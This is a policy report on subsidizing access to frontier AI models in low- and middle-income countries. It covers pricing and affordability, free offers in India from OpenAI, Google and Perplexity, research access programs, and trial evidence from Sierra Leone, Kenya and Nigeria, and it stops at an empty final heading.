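# Subsidized access to frontier AI models for developing countries

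## What is subsidized access, and how would it work?

Subsidized access to frontier AI means using an AI product or API for free or below its normal price, while the provider, a government or a donor covers the difference. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. An API (application programming interface) lets software send requests to a model. Most proposals concern people and institutions in countries that the World Bank classifies as low- or middle-income. For example, a student might get a free chatbot subscription, a start-up whose software calls a model thousands of times a day might get a discount, or a donor might pay a health ministry's bill.

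Subsidized access is part of a wider debate about benefit sharing, which means deliberate efforts to widen or speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts the options into three approaches. Companies and states could share the resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data and technical talent. They could also share access to finished AI systems, or share the financial proceeds, for instance by distributing part of AI companies' profits or of the taxes on those profits.

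Subsidized access falls under the second approach. Recipients avoid the cost of developing a model, and leading states do not have to give up scarce chips, but recipients get less freedom than they would with cash. In a summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, the Centre calls access sharing potentially "relatively tractable", provided there are safeguards against malicious use.

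Dennis and colleagues also distinguish three motives. Some advocates want faster economic growth and development in poorer countries. Others want technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its people's values and needs. Governments of the states that host leading AI companies may have geopolitical aims, such as winning partners for safety agreements or markets for their own firms. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, for example, considers monitored access to private frontier models as something the US government could offer to draw states into a coalition on safe AI development. Subsidized access fits the growth and geopolitical motives better than self-determination, since cheap use of a foreign model does not by itself teach a country to build one.

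### Applications, APIs and open weights

Most people know AI models through applications such as ChatGPT or Claude, which anyone with a suitable device, an internet connection and an account can use. Free versions exist in most countries, so a subsidy for an application usually buys higher usage limits or a better model. The choice of model matters. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described Astra as the company's "frontier model for your hardest projects" and Sol as its model for everyday work. A scheme that paid only for Sol would be useful to many people, but it would not strictly be frontier access.

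API access is for developers, who write software that sends text to the model and uses the reply. They usually pay by the amount of text processed. One developer with an API account can serve thousands of people who never open an account with the AI company, such as farmers who send questions to an advice line. Free API allowances tend to suit prototypes more than public services. For example, Dennis and colleagues note that in January 2025 Google let developers call Gemini 1.5 Pro for free up to 50 times a day. A subsidy for API use reaches the public only if the developer passes the saving on.

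Users can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, so there is no access fee to subsidize. They still have to pay for computing power to run the model and engineers to adapt it, so in practice universities, firms and governments use the weights directly and everyone else uses what they build. A subsidy for these models would take the form of computing credits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts benefit sharing and the diffusion of power among the four main benefits of releasing weights, because the capacity to develop and govern AI then spreads beyond a few countries and laboratories.

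Unlike downloadable weights, applications and APIs also leave the provider in control. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) named this arrangement, in which the developer uses technical and often bureaucratic means to control how people interact with the system. Users can use the tool but don't get enough information to make a modified version. The provider can therefore monitor use, limit it or withdraw access.

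Subsidizing the fee does not help people in countries where the product is not sold. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. A fee subsidy also does not pay for a phone, mobile data or electricity. About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, and according to Dennis and colleagues, 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

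### What access costs relative to income

Dennis and colleagues illustrate the affordability problem with prices from around the turn of 2025. ChatGPT Plus, the plan a user then needed for OpenAI's o1 model, cost $20 a month worldwide, or $240 a year. The World Bank then classified a country as low-income if its 2023 gross national income per person was $1,145 or less. A year's subscription therefore cost about 21% of average income in a country at that threshold, and a larger share in poorer countries.

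Dennis and colleagues also calculated the cost of API use, which companies measure and bill in tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. One million input tokens (text sent to the model) plus one million output tokens (text the model generates) cost $18 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call this moderate monthly use, and by their conversion it equals about eight books of input and eight of output. The $18 was about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, based on World Bank data published in 2023.

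By late 2026, prices varied more widely between models. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same rates for OpenAI's Astra. At those rates, the two million tokens in the original sum cost $48. They cost $12 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (a successor to the model used in that sum) and 60 cents with the small Claude Haiku 5.5. The Sonnet figure comes from doubling the half-price rates for non-urgent "batch" requests in LM Market Cap's *Anthropic API Pricing*.

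The low-income ceiling has changed less and is now $1,175 per head, based on 2025 incomes, according to GetMarks' *World Bank Releases FY2026–27*, a study guide to the new classification. The table below applies these figures. Its India and Ethiopia columns still use the monthly GDP per head implied by the original percentages, roughly $200 and $106, and its first row assumes that a plan still costs $20.

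| Monthly purchase | Cost | Share of average income at the low-income ceiling | Share of GDP per head, India | Share of GDP per head, Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $20 | 20% | 10% | 19% |
| Two million tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original sum) | $18 | 18% | 9% | 17% |
| Two million tokens, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.60 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Two million tokens, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $12 | 12% | 6% | 11% |
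| Two million tokens, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $48 | 49% | 24% | 45% |

The affordability gap has narrowed for ordinary models and widened for frontier models. A developer in Ethiopia can run a small current model for less than 1% of average income, while the same volume of text from a frontier model costs nearly half. The case for a subsidy is therefore strongest for the models that are most expensive to subsidize, and weaker than it looks for users who would be content with a less capable model.

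However, list prices overstate what a careful developer pays. A service that can wait for its answers gets the batch discount. A farming service that attaches the same crop manual to every question can store the manual with the provider. According to Anthropic's price page, processing the stored manual with Fable 5.2 then costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8. OpenAI also reports that its new models need fewer output tokens for demanding tasks, so the cost of completing a task can fall even if the price per token doesn't.

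The income side of the calculation also has a problem, because the low-income group is small. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* puts it at 11% of economies, and Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* puts it at less than 10% of the world's people. Most people live in middle-income countries. In the lower-middle group, where average income is now between $1,176 and $4,635, a $240 subscription costs 5% to 20% of that income. These averages also hide the gap between a software engineer in Bengaluru, who may find $20 a minor expense, and a farm labourer who cannot afford even $5.

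### Who could pay, and what can go wrong

The simplest option is differential pricing, which needs no public money. A company charges different groups of buyers, such as residents of different countries, different prices for the same product. Amazon's cloud division, Netflix and Microsoft all do this, and Dennis and colleagues stress that they do it for profit. A customer who will pay $5 but not $20 is still profitable if serving them costs less than $5. That condition is harder to meet in AI than in streaming because every reply uses computing power. At the start of 2025, no leading developer had adopted a sliding scale based on local incomes, though OpenAI later used country-based pricing for ChatGPT Go. The company could absorb the discount itself or recover it from richer customers. Dennis and colleagues consider steep price rises in high-income countries and a digital auction in which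 users bid above a low floor price, but they doubt that either is workable.

Price differences between countries allow arbitrage. A subscriber in London could use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through a server in another country, to appear to be in Dhaka and pay the price there. API access is probably even easier to exploit, because a reseller can forward requests from customers anywhere. Suppose a company cut its frontier price by three quarters in one country, from $48 to $12 for the two million tokens above. A reseller there could buy at $12 and charge customers in rich countries $30, still less than the company's list price. The provider could require a local bank card or identity document and cap each account's usage. But requiring a card would exclude some of the people the discount is meant for, and a cap would also restrict successful local developers.

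Companies may also feel that they have cut prices enough. Penetration pricing means selling below cost, or below the later price, to win users early. Dennis and colleagues suspect that leading AI companies already do this, citing press reports that some operate at a loss. If serving a subscriber costs $25 a month, a $20 plan loses $5 and a $5 plan loses $20. A company can accept the smaller loss in a rich country because it hopes to raise the price later. Where incomes are low, it has less hope of doing so, and each new user adds to its losses in the meantime. Dennis and colleagues conclude that a significant expansion of access through differential pricing "may be difficult". However, a company willing to lose money to win users may well accept larger losses in a large enough market.

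A scheme that ties eligibility to national income, such as a discount for low-income countries, could drop a country mainly because its population estimate changed. The World Bank moved Togo out of the low-income group in 2026, and the deciding factor was a census that cut the population estimate by 11.7%, which raised estimated income per person. Economic growth of 5.9% in 2025 and exchange rates also contributed.

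A government could pay instead, by reimbursing providers for certain users or uses. If the recipient country's government paid, its taxpayers would be funding a foreign company, so proposals for benefit sharing generally look to wealthier states. Those states have a reason to agree, since the subsidy can favour AI systems developed at home. Dennis and colleagues compare this to Germany's programme to support exports of its renewable energy technology to developing countries. But the same motive means that recipients get the sponsor's models, even if another country's model would be cheaper or handle their languages better. Funding is also a weak point, because only five of 31 donor countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023, and AI subscriptions for foreigners would compete with everything else in the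 aid budget.

Pooling the money would make the scheme less dependent on one sponsor. The usual model is Gavi, the alliance through which donors subsidize vaccine purchases in lower-income countries. A comparable AI fund could collect contributions from governments, philanthropists and AI companies, and could bargain with several providers over price. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) makes a related proposal for AI development funds and bonds issued through the World Bank and regional development banks, with debt relief for countries that meet set targets. However, it emphasizes building capacity and computing centres more than paying for model use.

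Unlike a vaccine, which protects a child for years, an AI subscription ends when the payments stop. The product also keeps changing, as when Fable 5.2 arrived two months after Fable 5.1. An AI fund would therefore have to pay indefinitely and keep choosing which product to buy. In 2023 the UK, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million, about $100 million, to AI-driven development in Africa. If spent entirely on $20 monthly subscriptions at list price, that sum would cover about 417,000 people for one year.

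Dennis and colleagues single out export finance as promising because, they argue, it suits US economic interests. An export credit agency lends money to foreign buyers, or guarantees their loans, so that they can buy goods and services from the agency's own country. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorized nearly $8 million for purchases of American AI technology. That is roughly $2 million a year worldwide, so the precedent is small. Export finance is also only partly a subsidy, since the buyer normally repays the loan, while the lending state bears the risk of default and the cost of any concession on interest. Borrowing makes less sense for tokens than for a power station that earns revenue for decades, because the buyer uses up the tokens within the month but still owes the debt, usually in dollars.

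A sponsor might prefer to restrict the subsidy to particular applications in health, education or farming. Dennis and colleagues regard this as one of the few options that governments and companies could start immediately, because a narrow application can improve a public service while raising fewer security concerns than a general-purpose model. Sponsors could pay developers directly, offer prizes, or use an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a product that meets a set standard once someone has made it. But under this restriction, outsiders decide which needs to subsidize, so a shopkeeper who wants help with accounts gets nothing. Someone must also check that an application sold as a farming adviser is really one, because it may run on the same general-purpose model available to everyone else.

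### Pairing access with limits

Dennis and colleagues treat misuse as one of five challenges for any benefit-sharing scheme. The other four are that sharing may be redundant, intractable, blocked by geopolitics or used coercively. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, goes further and includes safety in its definition of benefit sharing, which is the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, and access to them, "under conditions of safety". The framework's three pillars are redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer together with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The paper also sets out what recipient states need before they can use what they receive.

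The third pillar is the main addition. It makes benefit sharing closer to a bargain that combines wider access with restraint on the most hazardous capabilities. This suggests subsidizing models whose safeguards limit help with, for example, cyberattacks or biological weapons, and providing them through structured access so that the safeguards stay in place.

AI companies already sell access in roughly this way. Anthropic offers a single model in two versions, according to Vonk's *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026). Fable 5.2 is open to anyone and has tight safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5.2 relaxes those safeguards and is available only to users who pass a verification programme. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced Astra's lower API prices together with stricter cyber safeguards, which the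 company says may constrain some vulnerability research. A subsidy could adopt the same split between general and verified access without many new systems.

Subsidized access would also be unfair in the same way as the split between restricted and verified access. People defending a hospital network or a power grid, including those in poorer countries, sometimes need the capabilities that the safeguards block. If they cannot get through a foreign company's verification process, a discount on the restricted version would still leave them worse equipped than their counterparts elsewhere. A scheme meant to support both access and non-proliferation would have to pay for verification as well as tokens.

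*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), a companion piece from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes more concrete mechanisms. It was written for the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 and draws on a workshop of experts from richer and poorer countries. It uses "Global Majority" to mean, broadly, the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. One proposal is a public AI infrastructure modelled on India's digital payment system, with shared datasets, models and APIs, and computing credits for developers in partner countries. Another is to license proprietary models on terms similar to the differentiated licensing and patent pools that helped widen access to medicines. The piece also calls for a review, led by Global Majority countries, of AI's benefits and harms there after deployment.

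The companion piece also calls on the summit's signatories to commit to open-weight models. This is in tension with non-proliferation, because nobody can recall weights after release. The two aims are compatible if the open models are the modest, "resource-efficient" ones that the piece says the public infrastructure should prioritize, and if the most capable systems stay behind an API. On that reading, subsidized access covers frontier models, and open weights cover most of the rest.

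## What have AI companies offered, and why?

### Country-based pricing

OpenAI moved away from uniform worldwide pricing in August 2025, when it launched a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, only in India. According to NDTV, Go cost ₹399 a month at launch, compared with ₹1,999 for Plus and ₹19,900 for Pro, the plan for the heaviest users. OpenAI then extended Go to 170 more countries and, in January 2026, to every country where ChatGPT is available, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026). Go costs $8 a month in the US, and OpenAI sets local prices in some markets. Google also sells a heavily discounted plan, AI Plus, in dozens of countries, and added India in December 2025.

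A year of Go in India cost about $54, according to the Reuters report *With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data* (Khaleej Times, 2025). That is $4.50 a month, a little over half the US price and roughly 2% of India's monthly GDP per head. At the same exchange rate, Plus cost an Indian subscriber about $22.50, slightly more than the $20 an American pays. OpenAI made a smaller plan and discounted that for poorer countries, instead of cutting the price of Plus. A side effect is that arbitrage is hardly worthwhile, because an American who pretended to be in India would save $3.50 a month on a limited product.

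What Go offers has also changed. In January 2026 it mainly offered higher limits than the free version, with ten times as many messages, file uploads and images, and unlimited chats with GPT-5.2 Instant, then OpenAI's latest fast model. The Plus plan also included GPT-5.2 Thinking, for harder problems, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In August 2026 OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats too, so Go lost its biggest advantage for people who mainly type questions. Free and Go users now both chat with GPT-5.6 Luna, which Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) describes as the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family.

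The table compares the three plans as of December 2026, based mainly on OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* and *What is ChatGPT Go?*. The Indian price for Plus is from August 2025.

| | Free | Go | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price in India | ₹0 | ₹399 | ₹1,999 |
| Model in ordinary chat | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6.2 |
| Text chats | Unlimited | Unlimited | Limits on the slower "thinking" modes |
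| Images, files and data analysis | Basic limits | Higher limits | Higher limits than Go |
| Astra, OpenAI's frontier model | No | No | Yes, in Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| Advertising in India | Yes | Yes | No |
| API use | No | No | No |

Go therefore offers discounted access to ChatGPT but not to frontier models. Its subscribers can use a somewhat stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in Codex, but so can free users. Moon (2026) reported in October, in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, that the newer generation would reach everyone, but two months later OpenAI's help page still assigned Luna to Free and Go. The cheapest consumer plan with Astra is Plus, which OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* still lists at $20 a month.

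### The free offers in India

While OpenAI was introducing lower prices, companies were also giving subscriptions away. The first was Perplexity, an American AI search company, which in July 2025 offered a free year of Perplexity Pro to the 360 million customers of Airtel, an Indian telecom company. The plan normally cost about ₹17,000 a year, according to exchange4media's *Perplexity AI tops app store following Airtel deal, ousts ChatGPT* (2025), and within days of the announcement Perplexity's app ranked first in Apple's Indian App Store. Under the deal, no other Indian telecom company could offer Perplexity to its subscribers. BusinessGhana's *Perplexity sees India as a shortcut in its race against OpenAI*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, counts more than 25 partnerships between Perplexity and telecom companies worldwide.

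Google followed with a larger offer through Airtel's main rival, Reliance Jio. From November 2025, Jio's 500 million customers could get 18 months of Google AI Pro, worth about $400, for free. OpenAI then offered a free year of ChatGPT Go without a telecom partner. Anyone in India could sign up from 4 November 2025.

List prices exaggerate what these offers cost. If every Jio customer had claimed a $400 subscription, Google's offer would have been worth $200 billion at list price. But most of those customers would never have paid $400, many did not claim the offer, and unused subscriptions take almost no computing power. Even so, these offers were far larger than any aid programme for AI access. The 2023 commitment of $100 million to AI in Africa would have bought about 1.9 million one-year subscriptions to ChatGPT Go at the Indian price. ChatGPT had an estimated 180 million monthly users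 in India by January 2026, though not all had taken up the free year.

The offer removed a constraint for people who used ChatGPT heavily. Anees Hassan, a PhD student in Hyderabad, used to run into the message caps on the ordinary free version. He told Reuters that he spent three hours a day with the free Go and Gemini plans, finding citations, refining his writing and making images for presentations.

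### How the offers ended

Perplexity closed its Airtel offer in January 2026, and by late February OpenAI had stopped giving new users a free year of ChatGPT Go. *India's AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users* (2026), a TechCrunch article reposted on poweredbyai.app, presented the closures as a test of how many users would start to pay.

People who had already signed up kept their free year. The first free Go subscriptions reached one year on 4 November 2026, according to Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026), and each renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels. New sign-ups had stopped by late February 2026, so the last free years should end around February 2027. Google's offer lasts 18 months, so the earliest Jio customers to sign up will keep free AI Pro until about May 2027.

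OpenAI seems willing to accept much less than ₹399 from some customers. *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported in August 2026 that some subscribers who tried to cancel were offered three months at ₹99 a month. The offer could appear after they completed a survey, giving price as their reason and Gemini as their alternative. At about $1.10 a month, this is cheaper than any country-based price OpenAI has announced, but only people who try to cancel can find it. The offer also suggests that competition from Google's free plan was holding prices down.

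That same month OpenAI announced advertising for India. Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* reports that logged-in adults on Free and Go see labelled ads beneath ChatGPT's answers, while Plus and the more expensive plans have none. Gupta (2026), in an article with the same title, adds that advertisers will not see users' chats, memories or personal details, and that ads will not appear beside topics such as health and politics. Users whose free year has ended will now see ads whether they pay ₹399 for Go or use the free plan. The free plan has the same chat model with lower limits on files and images, so it will be the sensible choice for many people.

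### Uptake, revenue and retention

Most of the public figures on these offers are estimates by Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks mobile apps. It estimated that ChatGPT had 73 million daily users in India in early December 2025, seven times as many as a year before and more than twice the US number. India also accounted for over a third of Perplexity's daily users worldwide by its estimates, up from 7% the previous year.

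It is harder to say how much of this growth came from the giveaways. Downloads of generative AI apps in India grew fastest in September and October 2025, at about 320% and 260% year on year, before Google's and OpenAI's offers began. Perplexity's Indian downloads had already risen 600% in the second quarter, before the Airtel deal. Sensor Tower also credits new apps such as DeepSeek and Grok, upgrades to existing chatbots, and a trend for AI-generated images and videos. When Sensor Tower counted 73 million daily users in early December, ChatGPT Go had been free for about five weeks.

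Gemini's figures give the most reason to doubt that a free premium plan attracts many new users by itself. In the first weeks of the Jio offer, Gemini's daily users rose by 15%, to 17 million. The increase, about 2.2 million people, was equivalent to fewer than one in 200 of the customers who could claim the plan. Most of those customers may have found Gemini's existing free version good enough, or not wanted a chatbot at all.

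How often people used the apps also varied. In November 2025, 46% of ChatGPT's monthly users in India opened the app on a given day, compared with 20% for Perplexity and 14% for Gemini, although ChatGPT's giveaway was the least generous of the three by list price. Despite the giveaways, American users spent about 21% more time per week on the leading chatbot apps than Indian users did.

Revenue fell as use rose. India had about 20% of the world's downloads of generative AI apps in 2025 but about 1% of in-app revenue, so each Indian download earned roughly one twenty-fifth as much as a download elsewhere. ChatGPT's in-app revenue in India fell by 33% in November and a further 32% in December, a combined drop of more than half. Customers had little reason to keep paying for something others got for free. These estimates leave out subscriptions bought on company websites, so India's true share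 of revenue may be somewhat higher.

The giveaway cost OpenAI little revenue, because the country where its app revenue fell by half supplies only 1% of the world total. The computing power to serve the extra use probably cost more, but the amount is not public. The same offer in the United States would have cost OpenAI far more income, which helps explain why poorer countries can get free plans that richer ones do not.

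India's low spending extends beyond AI and is not typical of poorer countries. Apps of all kinds generate about $0.03 per download in India, compared with more than $0.20 in Southeast Asia and Latin America, according to poweredbyai.app's *India's app market is booming*. A company might therefore recover the cost of a free year more easily in Indonesia or Brazil, although both have fewer people to recruit.

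None of these figures shows how many people will pay once a plan stops being free. Perplexity had 19 million monthly users in India in January 2026, the month its Airtel offer closed, but that count includes people who opened the app only once that month. The ChatGPT Go renewals that began in November 2026 are a better test. Some people will pay ₹399 because they forgot to cancel, so the number still subscribed after three or four months will be more informative than the number charged in the first.

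### Programs for institutions

Offers to institutions reach far fewer people than the Indian giveaways, but they can include better models. OpenAI started one such program, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, in July 2026. It promised free access for 100,000 researchers by the end of 2027, beginning with 10,000 (*Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*). In November OpenAI doubled the target to 200,000 and announced 50,000 new grants on a first-come, first-served basis (*Broadening access to AI for scientists*).

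Each new OpenAI grant gives a researcher and two collaborators free Plus subscriptions for up to 12 months. If researchers use all three subscriptions, the 50,000 grants are worth $36 million a year at list price. Plus includes Astra in Codex and ChatGPT Work, so the grants fully qualify as subsidized access to a frontier model, unlike free Go. They are less generous per person than the July pilot's grants, which included GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, then OpenAI's strongest option for difficult research, and allowed four collaborators.

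The program is open to people in any supported country, but it is not designed for poorer ones. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, applicants must be research faculty or postdoctoral researchers at an eligible institution and must have published in the past three years. The eligible fields are biology, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics and physics, which excludes economists and historians. At launch, the institution also had to be a degree-granting university with high research activity. These rules would probably favor a postdoctoral researcher in Munich over a lecturer in Malawi who teaches all week and rarely publishes, even though the lecturer needs the $240 more.

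OpenAI runs a separate Researcher Access Program for scientists who want to build software, which gives API credits to qualifying projects, according to R&D World. Such credits can benefit people who have no subscription of their own, but they run out, and they run out faster when a project has many users.

OpenAI's Learning Accelerator is the program most clearly aimed at a poorer country. It offers AI tools and training to teachers and students in India. None of the consumer giveaways included training for teachers. The program's partners include the engineering university IIT Madras and AICTE, the national regulator for technical education. OpenAI says that India has the largest student population on ChatGPT and that the program should help AI deepen learning rather than replace it with shortcuts.

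### Stated aims and commercial motives

The companies publicly describe these offers as a way to widen access. Pragya Misra, an OpenAI executive in India, called the free Go offer part of a "continued India-first commitment". Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, said the Airtel deal would give millions of people access to advanced AI and help them with daily life. When OpenAI launched the academic program, it argued that advanced AI should benefit more than a few companies and rich laboratories.

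Analysts mostly see the offers as an investment. Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push* describes a contest for the largest share of Indian users, whose data and later spending would repay the cost. Sneha Pandey of Sensor Tower told TechCrunch that the companies were betting that people who use a tool early and often will form a habit and stay when the free period ends. None of the three companies answered Reuters' or TechCrunch's questions, so these accounts of their motives are inferences from their actions.

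The inference is strongest for later subscriptions as a motive, because OpenAI set the free year to renew at the full Indian price. A company that only wanted to give something away would have let it lapse. The telecom companies had their own reasons. Reliance launched Jio in 2016 with months of free data and calls, and built a base of over 500 million customers partly through such offers. A free AI plan gives customers another reason not to switch to a rival network.

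Advertising is a documented source of income, but not a documented reason for the giveaway. OpenAI announced its first advertising plans in January 2026, about ten weeks after free Go began, and said the ads would help keep ChatGPT free or affordable. Advertisers may pay to reach users who will never pay ₹399 for Go, which would give OpenAI a reason to keep serving them after the free year. However, advertisers usually pay less to reach people with less to spend, so advertising may support only the cheapest models in poorer countries.

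Five analysts told Reuters that the free plans would help companies collect conversations in India's many languages and dialects, often mixed within one sentence. Sagar Vishnoi of the think tank Future Shift Labs said that they "fill gaps in AI training data sets". OpenAI's terms allow it to use conversations with Go to improve its models unless the user opts out, as Hassan did. The same default applies to Plus subscribers who pay the full $20, so it is not a condition of getting Go for free. More use in India gives OpenAI more Indian data, but the idea that it made Go free for that reason is a guess, though a reasonable one.

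OpenAI treats academic researchers differently and does not train on their data by default, although it may study how they use ChatGPT and publish the results in aggregate. This shows that a company can offer free access without requiring users' conversations as training data in return. A government or donor that pays for access could ask for the same terms.

A subsidy can benefit users even when the company's motive is commercial. Hassan's extra hours with ChatGPT were just as useful to him whether OpenAI wanted to help students or to win customers from Google. His net gain depends on how much the tool helped him and on what he gave up in data, attention and any later charge he did not intend to pay.

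Companies' motives affect who gets an offer and how long it lasts. India has 730 million smartphones and some of the world's cheapest mobile data, at about nine cents a gigabyte, so a company could reach many people there and hope that a small share would eventually pay. Reuters noted that OpenAI's free year and Google's free AI Pro plan were available only in India. A low-income country with ten million phone users and expensive data needs subsidized access more, but is much less attractive to a company looking for its next market.

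## What do users in poorer countries gain?

Researchers have tested whether AI tools help people in African schools, clinics and small businesses by giving a tool to some people at random and comparing them with others. The trials found a clear gain in one set of schools, no proven gain for patients, and mixed results for businesses.

### Schools

The most encouraging result comes from a trial in Sierra Leone, reported in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). The trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 government-supported junior secondary schools. The researchers randomly picked half the classrooms within each school and grade to use Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini chatbot that mostly asks students questions instead of giving answers. Teachers used it in two of the four weekly mathematics periods for eight weeks, and students worked in pairs on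 a shared tablet or computer. The other classrooms kept their usual lessons.

All the students then took a mathematics test without AI. Students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google and Fab AI equate this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, a figure that is large partly because students there usually progress slowly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate.

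Students who were already good at mathematics gained most. The effect grew by about 0.2 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation in a student's starting score. If this holds across the whole group, a student who started one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06 standard deviations, while a student who started one above gained about 0.45. Google and Fab AI suspect that low motivation and weak reading and digital skills held the weaker students back.

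The students also received more than free access to a chatbot. Their teachers had a day of training, prepared prompts for each lesson and led a class discussion afterwards. A monitor at each school charged the devices and fixed technical problems. Teachers in the comparison classrooms had the same training but no devices, so the trial cannot separate the effect of Gemini from that of the tablets, the pair work and the new lesson format. Google helped run this trial of its own product, although an outside firm designed and scored the mathematics tests.

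The support probably also explains why so many students used the tool. About 69% reached the 12 hours the researchers asked for, whereas Google and Fab AI note that voluntary take-up of new educational tools often stays around 5%. Take-up of a free subscription without a timetabled lesson might be closer to 5%.

Even brief guidance on using AI may help people learn more from it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a laboratory trial in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto. Students with unrestricted ChatGPT later scored only 0.09 standard deviations above those who could just browse the web. Students who also had brief written advice on using ChatGPT to learn scored 0.86 above the web-only group. Both ChatGPT groups had the same free product, but one short session in Britain is a poor guide to the size of the effect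 elsewhere.

### Clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI assistant in 16 Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health, a private network. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of a doctor's work, entered their notes in an electronic record. OpenAI's GPT-4o checked the notes of 52 of the 103 officers and flagged possible mistakes. The other 51 used the same record system without AI. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

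Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate leaned towards a benefit, with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures.

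The assistant did improve the written record. Expert reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had used AI. Agweyu and colleagues write that an earlier study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered about 40,000 visits and also found better documentation and fewer errors.

Better notes may not mean better care, however. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports on 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, who wrote a care plan for each patient and then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician examined the same patient separately and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic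 physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

Part of the problem was that the model had only the health worker's notes. When the researchers gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

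### Small businesses

The business trial came closest to simply giving people access. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs through Facebook advertisements. One group got free, unlimited use of a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp, with regular reminders to use it. The other got a standard business guide and reminders to read it. The researchers surveyed both groups about revenue and profit four times over two months.

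The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the AI adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained over 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but chose different parts of it to act on. The median participant was 26 and had a college degree, so this gap appeared even among educated people who were already online.

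In both Sierra Leone and Kenya, the people who started ahead gained the most. A subsidy could therefore narrow the gap between rich and poor countries while increasing inequality within poor countries.

### What nobody has tested

None of these trials varied the price of a tool, and no published trial appears to have given free subscriptions or API credits to a random group of people in a poorer country. The nearest match is *The GPT Surprise* (2024), which tested free GPT-4 access in a large international coding course. Engagement with the course fell overall but rose among students from countries with low scores on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, health and education. Free access may therefore be more useful where people have fewer alternatives. But people who enrol in an online coding course already have a device, an internet connection and some technical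 confidence.

BIGD's *Bridging the AI Divide* describes a planned trial with 3,750 women in Tanzania that will test whether outreach messages and referrals increase use of a voice-based AI service. The trial also will not measure the effect of a subsidy. To do that, researchers would have to offer the same plan at several randomly assigned prices, including zero, and track people's use, grades or income.

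### Is price the main obstacle?

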